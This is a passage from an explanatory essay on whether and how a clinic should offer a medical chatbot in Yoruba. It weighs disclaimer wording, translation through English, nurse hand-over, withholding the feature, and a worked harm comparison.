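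The English figure in the first row averages all three groups, so comparing it with the other languages can mislead. The French figure is 12 points lower, but the French speakers reacted to confident and hesitant wording in much the same way in both languages, so they may have been less trusting than the others. Comparing the same person in two languages is more reliable. In that comparison, the Japanese speakers relied more on the AI in Japanese than in English, whether or not it sounded sure.

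If the clinic made its chatbot hedge every answer in Yoruba, users would have as much reason to doubt good advice as bad. People rely less on hedged answers, but hedging is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and the two Llama models in the study were about equally accurate however they phrased their answers. Models also rarely hedge unless someone instructs them to, and people trust a plain "The answer is" even more than an emphatic "I'm certain".

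A mild hedge might even increase trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found that people trusted an AI more when it expressed medium uncertainty. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a short commentary on Gemini's disclaimer, warns designers that attempts to reduce overreliance "can backfire" and advises them to test each one with the product's users.

Rathi and colleagues studied wording inside the answer rather than a fixed notice beside it, so their figures can't be used to predict how many Yoruba speakers would heed a notice. Their participants were also fluent in both languages, had nothing at stake, and could always look the answer up. A patient with limited English has fewer ways to check. The Japanese finding probably matters most for the clinic, because it suggests that an accurate translation of "this may be wrong" can be a weaker warning than the original.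 Rathi and colleagues didn't measure how strong a warning it is in Yoruba.

### A notice for the clinic's Yoruba speakers

Suppose the clinic runs the cheap model and finds mistakes in 22 of 100 Yoruba answers about medicines. When a patient asks about a medicine in Yoruba, the screen could show this notice, in Yoruba, directly above the answer:

> Before you stop, skip or change a medicine, talk to a nurse. When we tested this chatbot in Yoruba, about 1 in 5 of its answers about medicines had a mistake. Press here to speak to a nurse with a Yoruba interpreter. It is free.

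The patient who wants to stop taking her tuberculosis tablets learns from this that her question is one of the risky ones, how often the chatbot gets such questions wrong, and what to do next. With the usual footnote, she would learn only that the chatbot can make mistakes, which is true of every source of advice she has, and that she should double-check. She wouldn't learn how to do that if she can't read the English leaflet.

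The instruction comes first, in case she reads only one sentence. It tells her to talk to a nurse before stopping, rather than never to stop, because a patient with a severe reaction may need to stop at once and a nurse can tell her so. "About 1 in 5" is as precise as the test allows, since with 22 mistakes in 100 answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 31%. A figure from Anthropic's table would be worse than no figure, because "87% of the English score" looks like a good mark but comes from an exam, not a test of this chatbot.

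The clinic's notice to a Yoruba-speaking patient leaves out the comparison with English. Whether she should act on an answer depends on how often the Yoruba answers are wrong, however accurate the English ones are. But she still has an interest in knowing that English-speaking patients get a better service, because she might want to complain. So the clinic should publish its accuracy results for every language on its website, in each of those languages, where community groups and journalists can find them too.

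The notice tells patients what to do about their medicines, so a qualified translator should produce the Yoruba text once, and the software should show exactly that text. The clinic should not let the chatbot write or translate the notice. A few Yoruba speakers should then read the translation and explain in their own words what it asks them to do. If they take it as a formality, the translator needs to make it blunter, even if that makes it less faithful to the English. Some patients speak Yoruba but have difficulty reading it, so the notice also needs a recorded version.

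The language a patient writes in should trigger the notice, rather than the menu language. Otherwise someone who opens the English page and types in Yoruba would miss it.

### Handing the problem to the patient

A notice can leave the job of checking answers to the person least able to do it. An English speaker who doubts an answer can search the web, read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. A Yoruba speaker with limited English may find all of these hard, which could be why she asked the chatbot. Like the parents Khan's team surveyed, she may also be less inclined to question what a clinic tells her. The clinic can point to the notice if a wrong answer hurts her.

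This is a good argument against disclaimers alone, and it exposes a weakness in the argument from trust, which allowed a deployer to warn people instead of making its service reliable. A warning is of little use to someone who has no better source of advice. The clinic can rely on a warning only if it also gives her a better source that is free and about as easy to reach as the chatbot.

Providing that source costs money, so unlike a free footnote, it gives the clinic a reason to improve the chatbot first and write the notice for the mistakes that remain. Suppose the 80 Yoruba speakers each ask 50 questions a year, and a quarter of those 4,000 questions lead to a call with an interpreter. At the roughly $10 a call that the San Francisco hospital paid, the calls would cost about $10,000 a year, not counting the nurse's time. At the prices assumed earlier, moving the same patients to the strongest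 model would cost about $850.

The clinic could also save money by making the nurse hard to reach. To guard against this, it should record how many people press the button, how many give up and how long the rest wait. If the wait is two hours, a patient who discards a doubtful answer because of the notice has nothing to replace it.

A consumer app has no nurses to offer, but it can tell users in the United States that a clinic or hospital that takes federal health money must provide a free interpreter, which many may not know. This is less helpful than a button that connects them to a nurse, and it doesn't help someone who has no clinic. The app maker has to give those users better answers or offer less, because disclosing the problem doesn't solve it for them.

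### Scaring people away from good answers

The opposite worry is that a notice will work too well. It appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help a patient tell them apart, and she may stop trusting both. Suppose that without a notice patients follow 80% of the chatbot's answers, and with one they follow 50%. For every hundred answers, using the error rates assumed earlier:

| | Weakest Claude model | Strongest Claude model |
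|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 22 | 6 |
| Wrong answers followed, without and with the notice | 18 and 11 | 5 and 3 |
| Right answers followed, without and with the notice | 62 and 39 | 75 and 47 |

The notice leads patients to disregard three or four right answers for each wrong one with the weakest model, and about 16 with the strongest. These ratios don't depend on how strongly people react to the notice, as long as it affects right and wrong answers equally.

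Whether that trade is good depends on what patients who disregard the chatbot do instead. If they speak to a nurse, those who ignored a correct answer lose only some time. If they do nothing, some will miss advice they needed, such as to keep taking their tablets. The case for the notice is therefore strong when mistakes are common and dangerous and patients can reach a nurse quickly, and weak when the chatbot is nearly always right and patients would otherwise get no advice.

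So the clinic shouldn't put the notice everywhere. A patient who wants to move her appointment needs to see the new date and confirm it, not read a warning about medicines. Patients who see the same notice on every screen will also probably stop reading it.

The clinic should not attach a warning to a language just because it is "low-resource". If the strongest model gets 6 answers in a hundred wrong in Yoruba and 5 in English, a warning shown only to Yoruba speakers would put them off a service that is almost as reliable for them as for English speakers. At those rates, the clinic should warn both groups or neither, depending on how serious the mistakes are. If a patient writes in Tigrinya, which the clinic has never tested, it can tell her, "We have not checked this chatbot's answers about medicines in Tigrinya."

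A notice also goes out of date. Google last updated its overview of the Gemini app in July 2024, but by October 2026 Google DeepMind's *Model cards* included one for Gemini 4. Such changes make a figure like "about 1 in 5" outdated, though a general statement that AI can be inaccurate remains true. The clinic should rewrite the notice each time it repeats its test, since an old figure may deter people from using a better model or reassure them about a worse one.

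The clinic could test how its patients react before it relies on any of this. It could show Yoruba-speaking volunteers a mock-up with prepared answers, some right and some wrong, and randomly assign each volunteer to see the footnote, the full notice or no notice. For each answer, it would record whether the volunteer would follow it, ask a nurse or do neither, and it would correct the wrong answers before the volunteers left. The "neither" responses matter most, because a notice that mainly leads people to do neither has failed, even if it also reduces reliance on wrong answers.

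After launch, the clinic could compare two versions of the notice among its patients, though 80 people are enough to show only a large effect. If 4 of the 40 patients who saw one version contacted a nurse, and 16 of the 40 who saw the other did, the difference would be convincing, but a difference between 4 and 8 could easily be chance. Several clinics with Yoruba-speaking patients would learn much more by running the comparison together.

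## When should a deployer limit or withhold a feature in a language?

If the clinic network's test shows too many mistakes in Yoruba, the network can change what the chatbot does in that language as well as warn patients, since a warning doesn't make the service any better. From mildest to strictest, it could buy a stronger model, translate to and from English, have a person check risky answers, hand patients over to a nurse, restrict the chatbot to bookings, or switch it off in Yoruba. The network should try the milder options first because the stricter ones take more away from patients.

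### A stronger model

Moving the 80 Yoruba-speaking patients to the strongest model would cost about $850 a year at the prices assumed earlier. None of the other options is likely to help as much for that price.

The Hausa study by Oladimeji and colleagues shows how much the choice of model can matter. Each of its five small models gave harmful answers in at least a quarter of Hausa cases, while the frontier model gave none. Two of the small models were adapted for medicine but did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, so a clinic shouldn't assume that a medical model is stronger in every language.

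Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a model below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language unless someone has tested that model in that language. Frontier models need the same test, because those in the study answered at most 12 questions in Hausa. A model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time would have about a 7% chance of giving none in 12 questions.

Even the best model a clinic can buy may perform poorly in some languages. *BYOL* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on exam-style questions in Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic. The models' accuracy was more than 50% lower than in English.

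### Answering through English

Models learn far more from English text than from Yoruba. A deployer can therefore use software to translate the patient's question into English and the model's English answer back into Yoruba. This also gives staff an English record they can read.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared the two approaches on Global-MMLU, the test behind Anthropic's table. These are some of their results for DeepSeek-v3.1, a Chinese model:

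| Language | Correct when answering directly | Correct when translating into English first |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |

Translation made almost no difference in Spanish but a large one in Yoruba. DeepSeek got 72.8% of the Yoruba questions right by at least one of the two routes, answering directly in Yoruba or through translation. Out of every 100 questions, translation corrected about 34 wrong answers but also led the model to get about 11 wrong that it had answered correctly in Yoruba. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions explain some of both figures.

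Korean seems to benefit even more, with accuracy rising from 36.1% to 84.8%. The paper attributes the low starting score to a lack of Korean training data. But in another of its comparisons, changing the prompt without translating the question raised Korean accuracy from 36.7% to 77.6%, so the original prompt was probably at fault. The same change barely helped in Yoruba (45.2% to 46.4%), where the weakness seems real.

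Wu, Wei and their co-authors trained a small program to choose the better route for each question. It scored 63.7% in Yoruba, two points higher than always translating. But it needs both answers before it can choose, so the clinic would pay for two answers to every question.

In other tests, translation helped but did not fully make up for the loss in performance. The Inuktitut researchers built their own translator, and putting it in front of the three GPT models recovered 11.5 to 14.6 percentage points, only part of the loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model checked claims against supplied evidence. Its accuracy rose from 17.9% in Romanian to 50.5% when the researchers translated the material into English, but it scored 80% on material originally written in English. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for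 Multilingual Reliability* (2026) reports that translating more of the text fixed more misunderstandings but sometimes made correct answers wrong, especially in low-resource languages.

A mistake in the first translation affects everything after it, as *SoT* (2025) found with reasoning problems. If the software turns "may I stop my tablets?" into "may I start my tablets?", the model may give an excellent answer to a question the user didn't ask.

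The exam-style tests also leave out half of the clinic's task, translating the reply back into the user's language, because the model only has to pick an option. Translating in that direction may be harder. The Inuktitut translator scored 32.8 into English and 16.3 into Inuktitut on a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. This measure gives lower scores to translations into languages with long, complex words, so the true difference is probably smaller.

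Some AI systems already work partly through English without being told to. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that could use a translation tool and found that they tended to translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. Without the tool, three of the four models behaved less consistently across languages. When told to reason in the language of the task, the models complied less than 1% of the time.

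Translation also takes time and adds another system to test. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, a study of patient cases in Polish and English, raises privacy concerns as well. It found that the advantage of English depended strongly on the model, and suggests considering translation only for models that do much better in English. Where the gap is small, translation may not be worthwhile. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) put medical questions from Rwanda to several models. Four of them lost an average of only 0.15 points on a five-point scale when working in Kinyarwanda, the national language, instead of English.

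A deployer can also use English for only some steps. *MATRI*, the maternal-health chatbot in India, checks an English translation of a patient's message for danger signs, but searches its library using the original words. A bad translation could still make the system miss a danger sign, but it wouldn't stop it from finding the right leaflet.

Answering through English is a second choice for the clinic network, because Anthropic's strongest model already does nearly as well in Yoruba as in English without translation. The method makes more sense for a deployer that can't afford such a model, or whose patients speak a language no model handles well.

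### Human review and hand-over

Under human review, the chatbot drafts an answer and a Yoruba-speaking health worker approves or corrects it before the patient sees it. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and takes five minutes per answer, checking all 4,000 Yoruba questions a year would cost $20,000. Checking only the 10% about stopping a medicine, changing a dose or a worrying symptom would cost $2,000.

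Rutunda and colleagues consider human review unsustainable on a national scale. They paid expert evaluators $9.17 per assessment. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year. For a group of only 80 Yoruba-speaking patients, testing is expensive per patient, but reviewing the riskiest answers they receive is affordable. It is harder to find a reviewer who is available when they write.

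Review takes time, so it only suits questions that can wait. A patient who feels well and wants to stop her tablets can wait until the afternoon for a checked answer, as long as the chatbot tells her to keep taking them in the meantime. But the chatbot should hand over a patient with chest pain at once.

Handing over means connecting the patient to a nurse, with an interpreter if necessary. Interpreting costs about $10 a call, which is cheap for a few patients, though the nurse's time costs more. The chatbot also needs a rule for when to hand over. Handing over only when the model's confidence is low works badly in African languages.

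Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested that rule on seven downloadable models, using 500 exam questions in English and each of 16 African languages. The main measure of confidence was the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. Grimbly calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The result was 82% in English and 60% in the African languages.

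Grimbly estimated that a model could answer 7.6% of African-language questions (plausible range 5.1% to 10.4%) without exceeding its own error rate in English, if it answered only those it was most confident about. It would have to pass the other 92% to a person. Even 7.6% is optimistic, because Grimbly chose the confidence cut-off after seeing which answers were right.

These models have at most 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, so a frontier model's confidence might be a better guide to whether its answers are correct. Part of the problem also comes from the difficulty of the questions, since confidence was a poor guide on the hardest English questions too. The clinic would do better to hand over questions by topic. If every question about stopping a medicine goes to a nurse, the chatbot only has to identify the topic and doesn't have to assess whether it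 can answer correctly.

### Bookings only, or no service

The next limit is to let the chatbot handle appointments in Yoruba but not questions about medicines. Booking mistakes are usually less dangerous, and patients can catch many of them if the screen shows the new date and they have to confirm it. This limit is hard to enforce because patients mix topics. The patient with the tuberculosis tablets asked about her medicine and her Thursday appointment together. A chatbot that moved the appointment and ignored her question about the medicine would leave her thinking that nobody minded if she stopped taking the tablets.

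Withholding the chatbot altogether avoids that confusion, but the clinic still has to respond when someone writes in Yoruba. It should send a fixed message, prepared by a qualified translator, that says the chatbot can't help in Yoruba and explains how to reach a person and what to do in an emergency.

Developers restrict which languages their models should be used in, at least in writing. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the documentation for a downloadable model, names 12 supported languages, including English, Spanish, Tagalog and Thai. It lists use in any other language as out of scope, although Meta included 200 languages in the model's early training. A company may train the model further for another language, but is then responsible for using it safely in that language. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the same permission for earlier versions that support eight languages.

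The list is a poor guide to what the model can do, since it leaves out Chinese and Japanese as well as Yoruba. It also doesn't stop the model from replying in other languages. In its suggested instructions for the model, Meta names the 12 languages but also tells the model to reply in whatever language the user speaks. If a clinic copied these instructions, a patient who wrote in Yoruba might well get an answer in Yoruba, even though Meta had ruled out that use. To prevent this, the clinic itself would have to block Yoruba.

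Other companies are vaguer or more permissive. Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*, about a small model that runs on Windows computers, warns that some languages "may not be supported". Anthropic doesn't rule out any language in its customer guide and says that Claude keeps "meaningful capabilities" even in languages with little digital text. AWS set the clearest restriction by offering its health agent to patients only in English.

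### The levelling-down objection

Withholding a feature seems to make some people worse off and nobody better off. This is the levelling-down objection. Lang's *Levelling down revisited* traces it to Derek Parfit, who used it against the view that inequality is bad in itself. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) finds the same fault in many methods for making AI systems fair, which achieve equality by making every group worse off.

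A clinic that switched off its English chatbot until its Yoruba one caught up would be levelling down. Switching off only the Yoruba chatbot would widen the gap between the groups, because English speakers would lose nothing, so equality can't justify it. The only good justification is that the chatbot's answers do Yoruba speakers more harm than having no chatbot would.

Users are sometimes better off with no answer than with a wrong one. Oladimeji and colleagues point out that a patient is unlikely to act on an unintelligible reply but may act on a fluent, wrong one. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that two months of tablets are enough, she will probably stop taking them. If it tells her nothing, she might keep taking them because the packet isn't finished, or ask a nurse. But she might still stop, since she feels well and wants to.

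A failed parity test is a reason to improve the Yoruba service, not to remove it. An abstract published by the University of Oxford similarly proposes to "level up" AI in general by setting minimum acceptable thresholds for harm instead of demanding strict equality. The clinic could be right to keep a chatbot that is clearly worse in Yoruba than in English.

In the Rwanda study, evaluators scored answers on 11 qualities, including whether they left out anything important. The four models that could work in Kinyarwanda scored slightly lower there than in English, but still higher than local doctors and nurses who answered the same questions. A clinician's answer cost $3.80 to $5.43, probably more than it would in routine use, while a model's answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a cent. Withholding these models because of the language gap would have left the health workers with slower,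 more expensive and lower-rated advice. However, the evaluators seemed to prefer the models' longer answers, and the scores don't show how many patients either kind of advice would have harmed. A fifth model produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda, so withholding it would not have deprived anyone of useful advice.

A stricter duty on deployers could also lead some to drop languages. If offering Yoruba requires tests and reviewers and risks blame, an app maker can avoid all of this by no longer offering it. This is a serious objection to demanding near-perfect results from a company that had no duty to offer Yoruba. The objection is weaker for the clinic, which must serve its Yoruba speakers with or without a chatbot.

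### A worked decision

Whether the clinic should let the chatbot answer medicine questions in Yoruba depends on what patients would do without it. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, for every 1,000 questions:

- the chatbot gives 6 harmful answers, each of which harms someone
- a telephone line with a nurse and an interpreter leads to 1 harm
- people who get no answer suffer 8 harms, for example because they stop a treatment too early

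If the line reaches a share *a* of the people who need it and the rest get no answer, the harm without the chatbot is:

*a* × 1 + (1 − *a*) × 8 = 8 − 7*a*

If the line reaches 40% of callers, there are 5.2 harms per 1,000, fewer than the chatbot's 6, so the clinic should withhold the chatbot for medicine questions. If the line reaches only 10%, there are 7.3 harms per 1,000, and the clinic should offer the chatbot with a warning. Because the chatbot's harm rate is the same in both cases, the choice depends on how many callers the line reaches, and the two options are equal at two-sevenths, or about 29%.

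This comparison assumes that everyone uses the chatbot if the clinic offers it. A better design would try the line first and offer the chatbot only to patients whom the line can't reach:

| Harms per 1,000 questions | Line reaches 40% | Line reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the chatbot | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| No chatbot for medicine questions | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Line first, chatbot for the rest | 4.0 | 5.5 |

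The last row is the best in both columns, because the chatbot is worse than a nurse but better than nothing. That result depends on patients trying the line first. The chatbot is quicker, so some patients who could have reached a nurse will use it instead. In the 40% case, the design still beats withholding unless more than 60% of those patients switch, in which case the clinic should withhold the chatbot.

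If a stronger model halved the chatbot's harmful answers to 3 per 1,000, withholding the chatbot would be better only if the line reached more than 71% of callers. The clinic should therefore spend the $850 before it considers withholding the chatbot.

Real figures would be much less certain. If a test of 1,000 answers found 6 harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 13 per 1,000. The harm to people who get no answer is even harder to measure, because they leave no transcript. Some will ask a consumer chatbot at home, which may be better or worse than the clinic's. The clinic could call a sample of patients who gave up waiting and ask what they did next.

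The calculation treats the share of callers who get through to the line as fixed, but the clinic partly controls it. Answering all 4,000 questions a year on the line would cost about $40,000 in interpreter calls, or $1 for each of the network's 40,000 patients, plus the nurses' time. On the invented figures, this would cut harms from 24 a year to 4. A clinic that could pay for this can't defend a harmful chatbot on the grounds that only 10% of callers get through, because it chose not to answer the other 90%. In the United States, it already has to offer qualified interpreters under the federal health rule.

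The argument that an unreliable feature is better than nothing is more defensible when the deployer can't supply an alternative. A charity that offers a health chatbot in a district with two nurses may have no way to staff a phone line. It can fairly compare its chatbot with no answer, as long as it doesn't use the comparison to avoid making improvements it can afford.

### Who sets the threshold

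Someone has to decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. In the Hausa study, the small models' rate of harmful answers was 38% or 25%, depending on how the researchers settled their disagreement about harm. A similar disagreement at the clinic could determine whether the chatbot exceeds the acceptable limit.

The clinic's doctors and nurses have a strong claim to decide, since they know what happens when someone stops tuberculosis treatment early and are responsible for the patient. But they don't know whom Yoruba speakers ask when nobody answers the line, or whether those speakers would count a two-hour wait as getting through. They may also not realise that some patients would rather ask a machine about an embarrassing illness than speak through an interpreter who might know their family. The comparison depends on these facts, which Yoruba speakers know best.

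A study in Rwanda by Rutunda and colleagues offers a partial model for involving them. In it, 101 community health workers recorded over 7,000 questions in Kinyarwanda, based on cases they typically saw, and local nurses removed the unsuitable ones. The researchers consulted local stakeholders about how to score the answers, and added a measure of how well each answer reflected local conditions. The nurses and linguists were paid for each question they processed. The health workers got travel costs and a smartphone, but no direct payment for their time. A clinic that asks its patients for this kind of help should pay them.

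These people supplied questions and shaped the scoring, but they didn't decide whether to offer the service. The clinic could involve patients in that decision through a small paid panel of Yoruba speakers, including some who read little and some who have stopped using the chatbot. Clinicians would set a limit on serious harm before anyone saw the test results. If the results were below that limit, the panel would help decide between a weaker service and a longer wait.

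The panel shouldn't be able to raise the ceiling just because its members are willing to take the risk. Tuberculosis is infectious, and stopping treatment early can produce bacteria that resist the main drugs, so a wrong answer may harm people who never used the chatbot. The risk from a wrong answer about hay fever tablets falls almost entirely on the patient, so her preference should count for more.

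Any limit also needs an expiry date. A feature that the clinic has switched off produces no transcripts and probably few complaints, so nobody may notice when a newer model could do the job. Once the questions exist in Yoruba, repeating the 100-question test costs about $2,000. The test is too small to measure a rate like 6 per 1,000, but it would show whether a new model makes far fewer mistakes overall and justifies a larger test.
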